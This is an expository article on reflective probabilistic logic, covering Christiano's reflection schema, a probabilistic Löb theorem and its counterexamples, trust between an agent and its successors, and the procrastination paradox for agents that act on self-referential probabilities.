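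For another sentence, the even odds become certainty. Let Z be equivalent to "P(Z) ≤ 0", so that Z in effect says its own probability is zero. If ℙ(Z) were positive, the system would assign probability 1 to P(Z) > 0, and therefore probability 0 to Z, which is a contradiction. Hence ℙ(Z) = 0. The system then assigns probability 1 to the negation of Z, which is P(Z) > 0. It therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(Z) is greater than 1/n for some n, but also, for each ordinary n, to the claim that P(Z) is less than 1/n. A reader of the announcement used a sentence of this kind to ask whether the theorem produces only non-standard models, and one of the paper's authors confirmed that it does.

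Allowing only models with ordinary numbers would not avoid the problem. In such a model, the only number inside every interval around 0.5 is 0.5 itself, so the schema would make the system certain that P(G) = 0.5. G would then have probability 0, but its probability has to be 0.5. Any coherent distribution that satisfies the schema is therefore omega-inconsistent.

The same reader also sketched a proof that a reflective distribution cannot give positive probability to any single model, or to any single complete account of what is true. Take any sentence φ with probability q > 0, and a rational number p between q/3 and 2q/3. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ, and the probability of 'φ and ψ' is below p". The argument used for the liar sentence shows that ℙ(φ and ψ) = p. This splits φ into two parts, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ", each with probability at most two thirds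 of q. Each part can be split again in the same way, without end. A complete account of what is true includes exactly one part at each stage, so its probability is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, after ten stages, and this bound tends to zero as the splitting continues. A reflective distribution therefore leaves infinitely many sentences about itself undecided, whatever theory it starts from.

### How close this comes to defining truth

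A truth predicate for L′ would be a formula of L′ that agrees with the truth value of every sentence. The symbol P almost does the same for probabilities, since it agrees with ℙ to any finite precision on every sentence of L′, including those that contain P. The paper's closing remarks, quoted by Soares, describe Tarski's theorem as "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

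The paper's title suggests more than its theorem proves. In set theory or arithmetic, many sentences have a definite truth value but can be neither proved nor refuted in T, and the theorem does not guarantee that ℙ gives the true ones a high probability. P approximates the probabilities that ℙ assigns, and these may be wrong for sentences that T leaves undecided. The result is still useful for self-trust, since an agent that reasons about its own credences needs an accurate description of them before it can ask whether they are right.

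One commenter objected that ℙ is not definable in L, so the theorem might implicitly rely on a metalanguage. This is partly right. ℙ belongs to the mathematics done about the system, while the system itself has only the symbol P, which the schema ties to ℙ up to an infinitesimal. The commenter also objected that the theorem, as the draft stated it, was trivial, because a distribution that used only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. This was due to a misprint in the draft, which stated the schema for the sentences of L. The proof covered the sentences of L′, for which the liar G rules out any such distribution.

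Definability fails for a different reason when a distribution keeps arithmetic fixed at its standard model. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers distributions of this kind, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir introduced. Such a distribution gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, so a formula of arithmetic that defined it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A formula can define its values for simple empirical sentences, but not for all sentences of the language. This argument does not apply to Christiano's distribution, because that distribution is not tied to the standard model.

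### Gaps and gluts

Demski's main worry was that the schema is an implication in only one direction. Older theories of truth often keep just one direction of the Tarski biconditional "φ if and only if φ is true". Glut theories keep the implication from φ to "φ is true", and count too many sentences as true, including some along with their negations. Gap theories keep the implication from "φ is true" to φ, and count too few. The reflection schema resembles the direction that glut theories keep. Demski asked what would prevent a distribution from satisfying it trivially, by assigning probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P(φ) < b".

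Christiano answered that coherence prevents it. P(φ) cannot be both above and below the same number, so a coherent distribution cannot be certain of both. He also pointed to the converse with closed intervals, which gives the direction that seemed to be missing. Demski then tried to prove a symmetrical version, in which certainty that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b implies that ℙ(φ) does too. Christiano replied that this fails at the endpoints. For example, the system is certain that P(Z) > 0 for the sentence Z, but ℙ(Z) = 0.

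They agreed on how to describe the remaining errors. The system accepts slightly too many strict inequalities about itself (a glut) and slightly too few non-strict ones (a gap). For Z, it wrongly accepts "P(Z) > 0" and wrongly rejects "P(Z) ≤ 0". These errors are consistent with each other, and both are infinitesimal. Christiano was content with this and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. Another commenter would accept it only with a proof that nothing better was possible. Such a proof is short for the two most natural improvements, since H rules out the two-way schema and G rules out closed intervals.

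The comparison with gluts is therefore fair, although the reflective distribution, unlike an ordinary glut theory, contains no contradictions. Its errors concern only the boundaries between intervals. They are harmless when six decimal places of a probability are enough, but they matter when a decision depends on an exact threshold.

### What the proof leaves out

The existence proof is non-constructive because Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without giving a method for finding it, and nothing guarantees that there is only one. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* examines truth-tellers, sentences equivalent to the claim that their own probability is above some number a between 0 and 1. If the outer probability of such a sentence is above a, it must be 1, and if it is below a, it must be 0. It can also be exactly a. The schema allows all three values, so one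 reflective distribution could give a sentence probability 0 and another could give it probability 1 without either violating a rule.

The distribution is also not computable, because coherence requires logical omniscience. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that this omniscience extends to the output of every computation that finishes. Suppose that a program g could calculate ℙ(φ) to within 0.1 for every sentence φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "g returns a number below 0.5 for D". If g does return such a number, T can prove D by following the computation, so D has probability 1 and g should have returned at least 0.9. If g returns 0.5 or more, T can refute D in the same way, so D has probability 0 and g should have returned at most 0.1. Therefore no such program exists, and the argument applies to every coherent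 distribution, reflective or not.

The schema alone does not guarantee that ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P is coherent. The outer probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, but the schema guarantees only that the inner ones add up to 1 within every finite margin, which leaves room for an infinitesimal error. If T has a model with ordinary arithmetic, we can close this gap by restricting f(ℙ) to distributions that assign probability 1 to the statement that P is coherent. The restricted set is still convex, and the graph of the restricted f is still closed. The set is also non-empty, because interpreting P as a coherent distribution in that model makes the statement true. The fixed point then assigns probability 1 to its own coherence.

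Soares reports that the paper derives a contradiction from the assumption that a reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to the general statement of the reflection schema. The sentence H, equivalent to "P(H) < 1", shows how. If ℙ(H) were below 1, the schema would give "P(H) < 1" probability 1, and H would then have probability 1 too. Hence ℙ(H) = 1, and the system assigns probability 1 to "P(H) < 1". When the schema is stated inside the language and applied to H, it implies that if P(H) is below 1, then the sentence "P(H) < 1" has inner probability 1. But a system that assigns probability 1 to its own coherence also assigns probability 1 to this sentence having the same inner probability as H, and so an inner probability below 1. It therefore assigns probability 1 to the schema failing for H.

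Christiano pointed out in the comments on the announcement that the system assigns probability 0 to the general statement of the schema, even though the schema holds for every sentence and the system assigns probability 1 to each interval that correctly describes one of its own probabilities. This is more serious than uncertainty, because the system treats a true description of itself as certainly false.

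A parent assessing its successor needs the general statement, because the Vingean principle calls for a rule that covers all the successor's beliefs, and a list of correct statements about particular probabilities does not supply one. Weakening the schema might help, but when Soares wrote, nobody knew whether a weaker principle could capture the useful behaviour of reflection, be true of a distribution, and receive probability 1 from that distribution. Yudkowsky was careful not to claim that the Löbian obstacle had been overcome. He first wanted a computable version of the theory, and then a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

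## Löb's theorem with high probability in place of proof

Löb's theorem prevents a theory from trusting its own proofs, except where it has already proved the conclusion. Does something similar prevent a reasoner from trusting its own high probabilities? In *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), a post based on results from MIRI's workshop, Stuart Armstrong examined the most direct analogue. For any threshold t above 0, it reads:

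If the system is certain that "if P(Q) ≥ t, then Q", then it is certain of Q.

"Certain" means that the outer probability is 1, and it replaces "T proves". If the statement were a theorem, a reasoner could rely on its high probabilities only for sentences it was already certain of, and probability would be no improvement on proof. Armstrong found the step where the usual proof fails, and then showed that the statement is false.

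### Three conditions and a proof

Löb's proof is based on an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and uses three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions. The standard logics of belief satisfy the same three conditions. In the probabilistic versions below, e is any positive rational number.

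| Condition | For proof | For high probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessitation | If T proves A, then T proves □A. | If the system is certain of A, it is certain that P(A) ≥ 1 − e. |
| 2. Introspection | T proves □A → □□A. | The system is certain that if P(A) ≥ r, then "P(A) ≥ r − e" has probability at least 1 − e. |
| 3. Distribution | T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). | The system is certain that if P(A → B) ≥ 1 − r and P(A) ≥ 1 − s, then P(B) ≥ 1 − r − s. |

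In the probabilistic version of distribution, the shortfalls from certainty add up. If A and "if A then B" each have probability 0.9, B may have a probability as low as 0.8, so the product of the two probabilities, 0.81, is not a guaranteed lower bound.

The reflective distribution satisfies the distribution condition if it is certain that P is coherent, and the fixed-point proof can supply such a distribution. Necessitation follows directly from the reflection schema. For introspection, take r = 0.96 and e = 0.01. If the outer probability of A is above 0.95, the schema makes the system certain that P(A) > 0.95, and a second application makes it certain that this claim has a probability above 0.99. If the outer probability is 0.95 or less, the system is certain that P(A) < 0.96, so the "if" part is false and the condition holds trivially. With e = 0, this argument would fail for a sentence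 whose outer probability is exactly at the threshold.

Reasoners with limited computation satisfy even necessitation only in the long run. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that if an efficient program lists one theorem per day, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to that day's theorem approaches 1 as n grows.

Now for Löb's proof. Suppose that T proves □Q → Q. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence K equivalent to "□K → Q", the formal counterpart of the sentence about Santa Claus. T can then reason as follows:

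1. □(K → (□K → Q)), by the definition of K and necessitation.
2. □K → (□□K → □Q), by distribution, used twice.
3. □K → □□K, by introspection.
4. □K → □Q, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □K → Q, from line 4 and the assumption about Q.
6. K, because line 5 is equivalent to K.
7. □K, by necessitation.
8. Q, from lines 5 and 7.

For the probabilistic version, suppose the system is certain that if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q. Let K be equivalent to "if P(K) ≥ 0.95, then Q". The lower threshold for Q leaves room for some losses along the way. With e = 0.01, the system can reason from the supposition that P(K) ≥ 0.96:

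- The implication from K to "if P(K) ≥ 0.95, then Q" has probability at least 0.99, by necessitation. By distribution, "if P(K) ≥ 0.95, then Q" has probability at least 0.95.
- "P(K) ≥ 0.95" has probability at least 0.99, by introspection.
- Q therefore has probability at least 0.94, by distribution, and the assumption about Q gives Q.

The system is now certain that if P(K) ≥ 0.96, then Q. This corresponds to line 5, but line 6 does not follow, because the threshold in K is 0.95. The difference of 0.01 comes from the slack in introspection, and a smaller e reduces it but does not remove it. If introspection had no slack, the system could start from P(K) ≥ 0.95 and would become certain of K, then of P(K) ≥ 0.95, and then of Q.

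K's actual probability can lie in the gap. When Q is a contradiction, K is equivalent to "P(K) < 0.95", so it is a probabilistic liar sentence with an outer probability of exactly 0.95. K never becomes certain, so the proof cannot continue.

### A contradiction the system can safely trust

The theorem could still be true even if one proof of it fails, and a reader of Armstrong's post asked whether a different proof might work. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that Löb's theorem for ordinary provability still holds under certain weaker forms of introspection, and Payor's lemma, a related result, does not need introspection at all.

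Armstrong answered the question with a counterexample. It assumes only that the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let F be a contradiction. The system is certain of "not F", so by necessitation it is certain that "not F" has a probability of at least 0.95. It is then certain that P(F) ≤ 0.05, and therefore that "P(F) ≥ 0.9" is false. An implication with a false "if" part is true, so the system is certain that

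if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F.

The probabilistic Löb theorem implies that the system would have to be certain of F, but it is certain that F is false. The same argument works for every threshold above 0, and it still works if the system knows only that the two probabilities add up to something arbitrarily close to 1.

A theory T also proves "not F", but this argument fails for T. A proof of "not F" does not let T prove that F has no proof, since an inconsistent theory would prove both. Proving that F has no proof would amount to proving T's own consistency. With probabilities, however, a high value for "not F" forces a low value for F. This step relies on the laws of probability, so the counterexample works only for a reasoner that knows its own probabilities obey them.

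The counterexample also shows why introspection needs slack. With exact introspection, the system could complete Löb's proof and become certain of F. Armstrong concludes that no coherent system can have exact introspection while knowing that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The inconsistency Cieśliński and colleagues found when they added the axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then P(P(φ) = 1) = 1" is an example, since their axiom is exact introspection for the case of certainty.

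### Trusting any positive probability

Armstrong left open whether the system must be certain of A whenever it is certain that "if P(A) > 0, then A". His counterexample does not cover this case because his conditions make the system certain only that P(F) is below 0.1, below 0.01, and so on for each particular number. One reader explained that the system must not be able to combine these claims into a general one, or it could conclude that a probability is exactly 0. For the sentence Z, equivalent to "P(Z) ≤ 0", that conclusion would contradict the system's certainty that P(Z) > 0.

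Armstrong did not think a Löb theorem for this case would matter much. The inner probability only approximates the outer one, so "P(A) > 0" is "almost always" true, and it would not be surprising if something implied by a statement that is almost always true were also true. Z illustrates his point because its outer probability is 0.

The theorem also fails here if the system is certain that P is fully coherent, which includes giving every contradiction a probability of exactly 0. Such a system is certain that P(F) = 0, and therefore that "if P(F) > 0, then F", but it still rejects F. Knowing P(F) exactly is harmless because F does not refer to its own probability.

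### Truth-tellers

Löb's theorem can also be used to show that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, since T proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" directly from the equivalence. Without the theorem, the sentence seems as if it could be either provable and true or unprovable and false. Maurmann, in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, hoped that a probabilistic version would settle the probabilistic truth-tellers in the same way.

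The truth-teller V is a sentence equivalent to "P(V) > 0.9". The reflection schema allows P(V) to be 0, 0.9 or 1. The system is certain that if P(V) > 0.9, then V, because this is half of the equivalence. A probabilistic Löb theorem would therefore require P(V) = 1.

Maurmann's attempt used a sentence M equivalent to "if P(M) > 0, then P(Q) = 1". Suppose the outer probability of M is positive. By the schema, the system assigns probability 1 to "P(M) > 0", so it assigns positive probability to "P(Q) = 1". The converse of the schema then implies that the outer probability of Q is 1. So if the outer probability of M is positive, the outer probability of Q is 1, which is M with outer probabilities in place of inner ones.

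Nothing makes the system accept M, because M amounts to "P(M) = 0 or P(Q) = 1", a claim about exact values, and the schema gives the system certainty only about open intervals. If the outer probability of Q is below 1, the system is certain that P(Q) < 1, so M reduces to "P(M) = 0". M then behaves like Z and has probability 0, so the system rejects it even though it correctly describes the outer probabilities.

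Moving the thresholds does not help. The schema applies to the condition on M only if it is a strict inequality, such as "P(M) > 0.1". But this condition is the "if" part of the sentence, so the sentence is false when the condition is true and the rest fails. Making the whole sentence a strict claim would require a non-strict inequality in the "if" part. Ordinary provability has no boundary values of this kind, so the problem does not arise in Löb's original argument.

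Maurmann had a more general reason to expect the Löb argument to fail. The converse of the schema resembles the principle □□Q → □Q, which is true of arithmetic but not provable in it for every Q. If a theory proved the principle for every Q, then every □Q would be a theorem, by Löb's theorem. A reflective distribution satisfies the probabilistic counterpart of this principle without becoming certain of everything, so some step of the argument had to fail.

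The truth-tellers remain undecided, and the fixed-point proof from the previous section shows that more information about the schema would not settle them. The proof still works when restricted to distributions that give V probability 1. The description of any such distribution puts P(V) above 0.9, so every distribution that gives this description probability 1 also gives V probability 1. The corrections therefore stay within the restricted set, and the proof yields a fixed point there. The same argument works for probability 0, so some reflective distributions give V probability 1 and others give it probability 0.

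### Is self-trust now free?

Armstrong ended by saying that the result posed "no real problems" for identical probabilistic systems trusting each other to within a small margin. A comment under the post went further: agents could now trust their future copies without weakening their mathematics, once someone had found a P that was both defined and computable. If Löb's theorem is the obstacle and the theorem fails, this inference is tempting. To test it, consider the probabilistic soundness schema with threshold 0.9:

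if P(φ) > 0.9, then φ, for every sentence φ.

Let L be equivalent to "L does not have probability above 0.9", and suppose that a reflective system is certain of the schema for L. If P(L) > 0.9, then L follows by the schema; otherwise, it follows by the definition of L. The system is therefore certain of L. The reflection schema then makes it certain that P(L) > 0.9, which is equivalent to the negation of L. So the system is certain of both L and its negation, which coherence forbids.

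The argument closely resembles the version of the Kaplan–Montague paradox that concerns truth. The soundness schema corresponds to that paradox's principle that whatever is true is the case, and the reflection schema corresponds to its rule that whatever has a proof is true. The argument does not use Löb's theorem, so the theorem's failure does not block it.

The failure does make trust possible in many cases where a proof-based agent would have none. How much trust the reflective distribution has in each instance of the schema depends on the outer probability of φ:

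- If it is below 0.9, the system is certain that P(φ) < 0.9, and therefore certain of the instance.
- If it is above 0.9, the system is certain that P(φ) > 0.9, so the instance has the same probability as φ.
- If it is exactly 0.9, the instance has a probability of at least 0.9, since φ implies it.

Every instance therefore has a probability of at least 0.9. The instance for L is equivalent to L, so its probability is exactly 0.9. Apart from some sentences exactly at the threshold, the system can be certain of an instance only when the instance is trivial or the system is already certain of φ. Even without self-reference, a single sentence with probability 0.95 prevents the system from being certain of the whole schema. Because of L, no reflective distribution can avoid the problem by having no such sentences.

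### Trust held with less than certainty

An agent that trusts a successor needs the successor to be right about many things at once, and a probability of 0.9 for each instance of the schema does not guarantee this. Consider a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each sentence of the form "ticket n will lose" has probability 0.99, and the system is certain that all these probabilities are above 0.9. Each of the 100 corresponding instances of the schema is therefore highly probable, but their conjunction has probability 0, because if they all held, every ticket would lose.

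A better requirement is that φ should have a probability above 0.9 conditional on P(φ) > 0.9. The lottery satisfies this, since each ticket still has a 0.99 chance of losing. L does not, because the condition "P(L) > 0.9" has outer probability 0.1 and is the negation of L, so the probability of L given this condition is 0. The system assigns the instance for L a probability of 0.9 only because P(L) is probably not above the threshold, and the instance is false whenever P(L) is above it.

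The problem extends to trust in another reasoner. Schechter describes an argument of Campbell-Moore's against deferring to any expert, where deferring means that one's credence in A should be at least 0.5 given that the expert's is at least 0.5, and below 0.5 given that the expert's is below 0.5. Let A be equivalent to "the expert's credence in A is below 0.5". If the expert's credence is at least 0.5, A is false, so one's credence given that condition should be 0. If the expert's credence is below 0.5, A is true, so one's credence given that condition should be 1. At least one of the two conditions has positive probability, and deference gives the wrong answer under either. The expert could be a successor with a different design, and the argument does not require the parent to know its own credences.

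Exact conditional trust even brings back a result much like Löb's. Schechter considers the principle that, for all A and B, the sentence

A, and Cr(A) = Cr(A and B)

has the same rational credence with "and B" added as without it. Roughly, if A holds and B is certain given A, then B should hold too. Let C be equivalent to "Cr(C) = Cr(C and X)", where X is any sentence at all. Applied to C and X, the principle gives Cr(C) = Cr(C and X). This is C, so C is proved and has credence 1. Then "C and X" also has credence 1, and so does X. The reflective distribution escapes because it is not committed to principles about the exact equality of its probabilities.

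### Restricted classes and softened thresholds

Another option is to trust only sentences that do not mention probability. This restriction is natural because all the counterexamples to conditional trust so far refer to someone's probabilities. The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues has an axiom of this kind, under which a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it is true. The theory remains consistent and proves no new mathematics.

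This is a strong form of trust, but it does not solve the proof-based parent's problem. To rely on its successor's theorem φ, the parent would first need to know that whatever the successor proves has probability 1, then use the axiom to conclude that φ is true. If both agents use the same theory S, the parent cannot establish the first step in general, even for arithmetic, because that step and the axiom would together give S the soundness schema for arithmetical sentences, and hence a proof of its own consistency.

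Cieśliński and colleagues ask whether a consistent S could instead prove that every sentence has probability 1 given that S proves it, whenever that condition has positive probability. This amounts to giving probability 1 to every instance of the ordinary soundness schema. They do not know of an answer.

A restriction to sentences without P also excludes much of what a self-modifying agent needs to know, because a successor will have beliefs about its own successors, and those beliefs are about probabilities. A workable restriction would have to allow such sentences but exclude L. No simple grammatical test can do this, because L is built from ordinary arithmetic and P.

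Softened thresholds keep L in the language but change the test. The sharp test "P(φ) > 0.9" fails for L whenever L is true and passes whenever L is false, so passing is perfect evidence against L. The softened test instead uses a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as P(φ) goes from 0.89 to 0.91. The inner probability of L is within an infinitesimal of 0.9, so its weight is within an infinitesimal of one half whether L is true or false. The weight is therefore no longer evidence for or against L, and the weighted probability of L is 0.9.

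For a reflective distribution, the same reasoning applies to every sentence. If the weight is more than infinitesimal, the weighted probability of φ equals its outer probability, which is at least 0.89. The agent can no longer act differently on the two sides of an exact threshold, and its guarantee is slightly below 0.9. Logical inductors use this kind of softened threshold to trust their later beliefs.

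## What happens when agents act on the reflective distribution

A reflective distribution describes its own probabilities to within any finite margin, but a self-modifying agent also has to act on them. Fallenstein and Soares use a button to show how self-trust can go wrong. The agent's only goal is that somebody presses the button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it or an identical successor faces the same choice at the next step.

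Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, and it trusts its successor. It can reason that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later. Someone presses it in both cases, so the agent may wait. The same argument is available at every step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The argument would be valid in a theory that had the soundness schema for itself, but ZFC lacks that schema, so an agent that relies on ZFC cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

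### The button with probabilities

The agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all consult the same reflective distribution ℙ. This is an idealisation, since no program can compute ℙ. Let Aₙ be the sentence "agent n presses" and Lₙ the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". Agent n waits if ℙ(Lₙ) is more than 0.99 and presses otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser would follow this rule if achieving the goal added 1 to its utility and pressing subtracted 0.01, since pressing would then have an expected utility of 0.99 and waiting would have an expected utility of ℙ(Lₙ).

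Inside the language, the rule becomes

Aₙ ↔ P(Lₙ) ≤ 0.99.

Each Lₙ is about the choices of later agents, and those choices depend on the probabilities of further sentences of the same kind. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a single formula that satisfies the rule for every n.

No Lₙ can have a probability below 0.99. Suppose ℙ(L₅) were 0.9. If some agent after agent 6 presses, then some agent after agent 5 does, so L₆ implies L₅ and ℙ(L₆) is at most 0.9. By the reflection schema, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L₆) < 0.99, and therefore to agent 6 pressing. But then L₅ also has probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that it has probability 0.9. The same argument works for every n and every value below 0.99.

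Now suppose that every Lₙ has probability 1. Every agent then waits, so none ever presses the button. For each n, since ℙ(Lₙ) = 1, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(Lₙ) > 0.99, and therefore to the statement that agent n waits. It also assigns probability 1 to the statement that some later agent presses the button.

No finite number of these certainties conflict, even though they look contradictory. Given any finite collection of them and any finite part of the distribution's description of itself, let N be the highest-numbered agent they involve. If we interpret P so that P(Lₘ) = 0 for every m above N, then all the agents after N press, and every claim in the collection holds. By the compactness theorem, a collection of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. The fixed-point proof therefore still works when we restrict it to distributions that give every Lₙ probability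 1, and it yields a reflective distribution on which all the agents wait.

### An agent with a non-standard number

In the models behind this distribution, an agent with a non-standard number presses the button. The distribution gives probability 0 to "agent n presses" for each standard n, but probability 1 to "some agent presses". This is a failure of omega-consistency, and the procrastination depends on it. If the probability that some agent presses could never exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual agents, it would be 0, and the agents would have no reason to wait.

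The agents have no consistent plan if they are numbered only with ordinary numbers. Suppose each agent knew exactly what the others would do and pressed if and only if no later agent would. If agent 7 presses, then nobody after it presses. But then agent 8 has no later agent to rely on and must press, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every agent, so nobody presses, but in that case every agent should have pressed. Stephen Yablo's 1993 paradox has the same structure, with an endless list of sentences each claiming that all the later ones are untrue. The reflective distribution avoids the contradiction by moving the press beyond every agent that exists.

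Proof-based agents face a closely related problem. In a write-up from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves the next theory sound, then all of the theories have only non-standard models.

### When the system knows that P is coherent

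The derivation allowed P(Lₙ) to be high for some agents and 0 for later ones without requiring the inner probabilities to obey the laws of probability. But as the fixed-point proof showed, a reflective distribution can also assign probability 1 to P being coherent, and a distribution that does so cannot assign probability 1 to every Lₙ.

If agent m presses, then P(Lₘ) ≤ 0.99. For any later agent k, Lₖ implies Lₘ, so a coherent P also gives Lₖ at most 0.99, and agent k presses too. Every Lₙ is therefore equivalent to the single sentence E, "infinitely many agents press", and has the same outer probability as E.

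If that probability were above 0.99, the system would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(E) > 0.99. Since E implies every Lₘ, it would also assign probability 1 to the statement that P(Lₘ) > 0.99 for all m, including the non-standard ones. Then no agent would press, and every Lₙ would have probability 0. The probability cannot be below 0.99 either, so it is exactly 0.99.

An agent that waits only if the probability is *more* than 0.99 now presses. If we change the rule so that an agent also waits at exactly 0.99, the same calculation gives 0.99, and every agent waits forever. The outcome therefore depends on how the agents treat an exact tie, but a reflective distribution may not assign the right probabilities to exact comparisons involving its own values. A machine that could only approximate ℙ could never confirm that there was a tie.

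### Fallenstein's result

Fallenstein examined the problem in a technical report, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions. Fallenstein and Soares state the result that the system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to the paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". The derivation above supports this for a system that is not certain of P's coherence. If the system is certain of P's coherence, the paradox returns in this version of the problem only for agents that wait at a tie.

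*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* constructs a similar sequence for reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output probabilities of machines that may call the same oracle. It defines Bₙ, the claim that agent n or a later agent presses, recursively as "agent n presses or Bₙ₊₁ holds". Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ has probability below 1, and otherwise may press or not. If any Bₙ had probability below 1, Bₙ₊₁ would too, so agent n would press and Bₙ would have probability 1, a contradiction. Every Bₙ therefore has probability 1, so no agent has to press.

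This recursion has no base case, so "every Bₙ is true and nobody presses" satisfies all the definitions without any non-standard numbers. The post notes that the proof for Christiano's logic does not define the later press by recursion. The definition of Lₙ above does not use recursion either. It requires a particular agent to press, so a false Lₙ can be certain only if the distribution allows non-standard agents.

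### Finite horizons

The simplest repair is to add a last agent, which guarantees that someone presses the button but delays the press as long as possible. If agent 100 is the last, L₁₀₀ is certainly false and agent 100 presses. The system can derive this, so it assigns probability 1 to L₉₉ and all the earlier sentences, and agents 1 to 99 wait.

One commenter on the oracle post pointed out that the paradox requires an endless chain of successors. A finite universe would end the chain, and so would a countdown that the first agent builds into its successors. But the countdown has much the same drawback as the descending theories T₇, T₆, T₅ and so on, since each agent can trust its successor only by allowing it fewer further steps. The agents also need to know the specific number of the last step, because if they know only that a last step exists, a reflective distribution can give it a non-standard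 number.

Another commenter found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many systems of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such situations seem very unlikely. The best answer in the discussion was that a human sees immediately that the button must be pressed now, so a formalism that doesn't reach that conclusion fails to capture some ordinary reasoning. The finite case partly supports the worry, because with a million agents, the first 999,999 wait and the goal depends entirely on the last one still existing and working.

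### Discounting the future

Discounting makes a late press worth less than an early one. Suppose a press k steps from now is worth 0.999ᵏ, while pressing now still carries a penalty of 0.01 and so is worth 0.99. A press ten steps away is worth slightly more than 0.99, and one eleven steps away is worth about 0.989. Agent 1 may therefore wait only if it expects a successor to press soon. Except in exact ties, each agent's choice is certain to the system, so if agent 1 waits, one of the next ten agents presses. A press at a non-standard time is worth only an infinitesimal amount, so it can no longer justify waiting.

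Fallenstein suggested a more general condition for reflective oracles, that utility should be a continuous function of the actions, so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference. The original goal violates this because a press is worth 1 however late it comes, while no press is worth 0. Fallenstein hoped to prove an optimality result for continuous utilities, and the post raised the possibility of adapting such a solution to Christiano's logic. Continuity prevents the distribution's false beliefs about the distant future from having much effect on decisions, though it doesn't correct them.

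But this repair changes the agent's goal. At a discount of 0.999 per step, an outcome 10,000 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same outcome now. A continuous utility function can discount much more slowly, but there must still be some time after which nothing matters much. One participant in the discussion asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts for t steps and then dies would be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks there is no such time has a discontinuous utility function, and this repair would misrepresent what they want.

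Discounting also helps proof-based agents. In the infinite sequence of sound theories that Fallenstein and Soares describe, each theory trusts the next only for claims that a computation can check case by case. If the discount factors have a finite, computable total, they limit how much utility can come after any given time. A comparison between two infinite sums of utility is then equivalent to a list of inequalities between finite sums, each with an allowance for everything later. If the utilities are also computable rational numbers, a computation can check each inequality, and the agent can trust its successors' proofs that one action is at least as good as another. The trust does not extend to "Somebody will eventually press the button", because that claim does not have this form.

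### Weakening reflection

Another approach changes the beliefs instead of the goal. A commenter on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* looked for a way to break Fallenstein's proof. One idea was to give the reflection principle a fixed margin of error ε, so that one could no longer prove that the probability of an eventual press was above 1 − ε.

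A margin could help. Suppose the system's beliefs about its own probabilities need only be accurate to within 0.01. It could then give every Lₙ a probability of 0.985. It would assign probability 0.985 to the case where the inner value is 0.98 for every agent and they all press, and probability 0.015 to the case where the inner value is 0.995 for every agent and nobody does. Both values are within 0.01 of the true one, and neither case involves a non-standard agent. The real agents see 0.985 and press. But the looser schema doesn't require this distribution. It still permits every distribution that the original schema does, including the one on which all the agents wait.

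The commenter's principle concerned the system's beliefs about its own reflection. If the principle allows for errors in the probabilities as well as in the intervals, each instance of it follows from the original schema. But an agent would want to be certain of the general statement. Someone in the thread recalled that Christiano probably had a proof that such certainty is impossible for small enough ε. Someone later sketched how such a proof might go and asked for others to check it.

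The post also proves that no reflective distribution gives positive probability to the combination of P's coherence and the general schema. This rules out the earlier idea that a system might gain reflective power by giving its own reflection principle some positive probability and then repeatedly conditioning on it.

### Actions with probability zero

Agents that act on ℙ face another difficulty besides the button. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed a choice between two actions. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", so that G has probability 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, while action B always yields 5. A's expected payoff is therefore 9. But suppose that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff *conditional on taking it*, and that ℙ is certain the agent will take B.

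A then has outer probability 0, and its inner probability may be a positive infinitesimal. To find the probability of G conditional on A, the agent divides one infinitesimal by another, and the reflection schema does not constrain the ratio. If the ratio is 0.6, A appears to be worth only 4. The agent takes B, as ℙ predicted, so it never sees evidence against its mistaken estimate.

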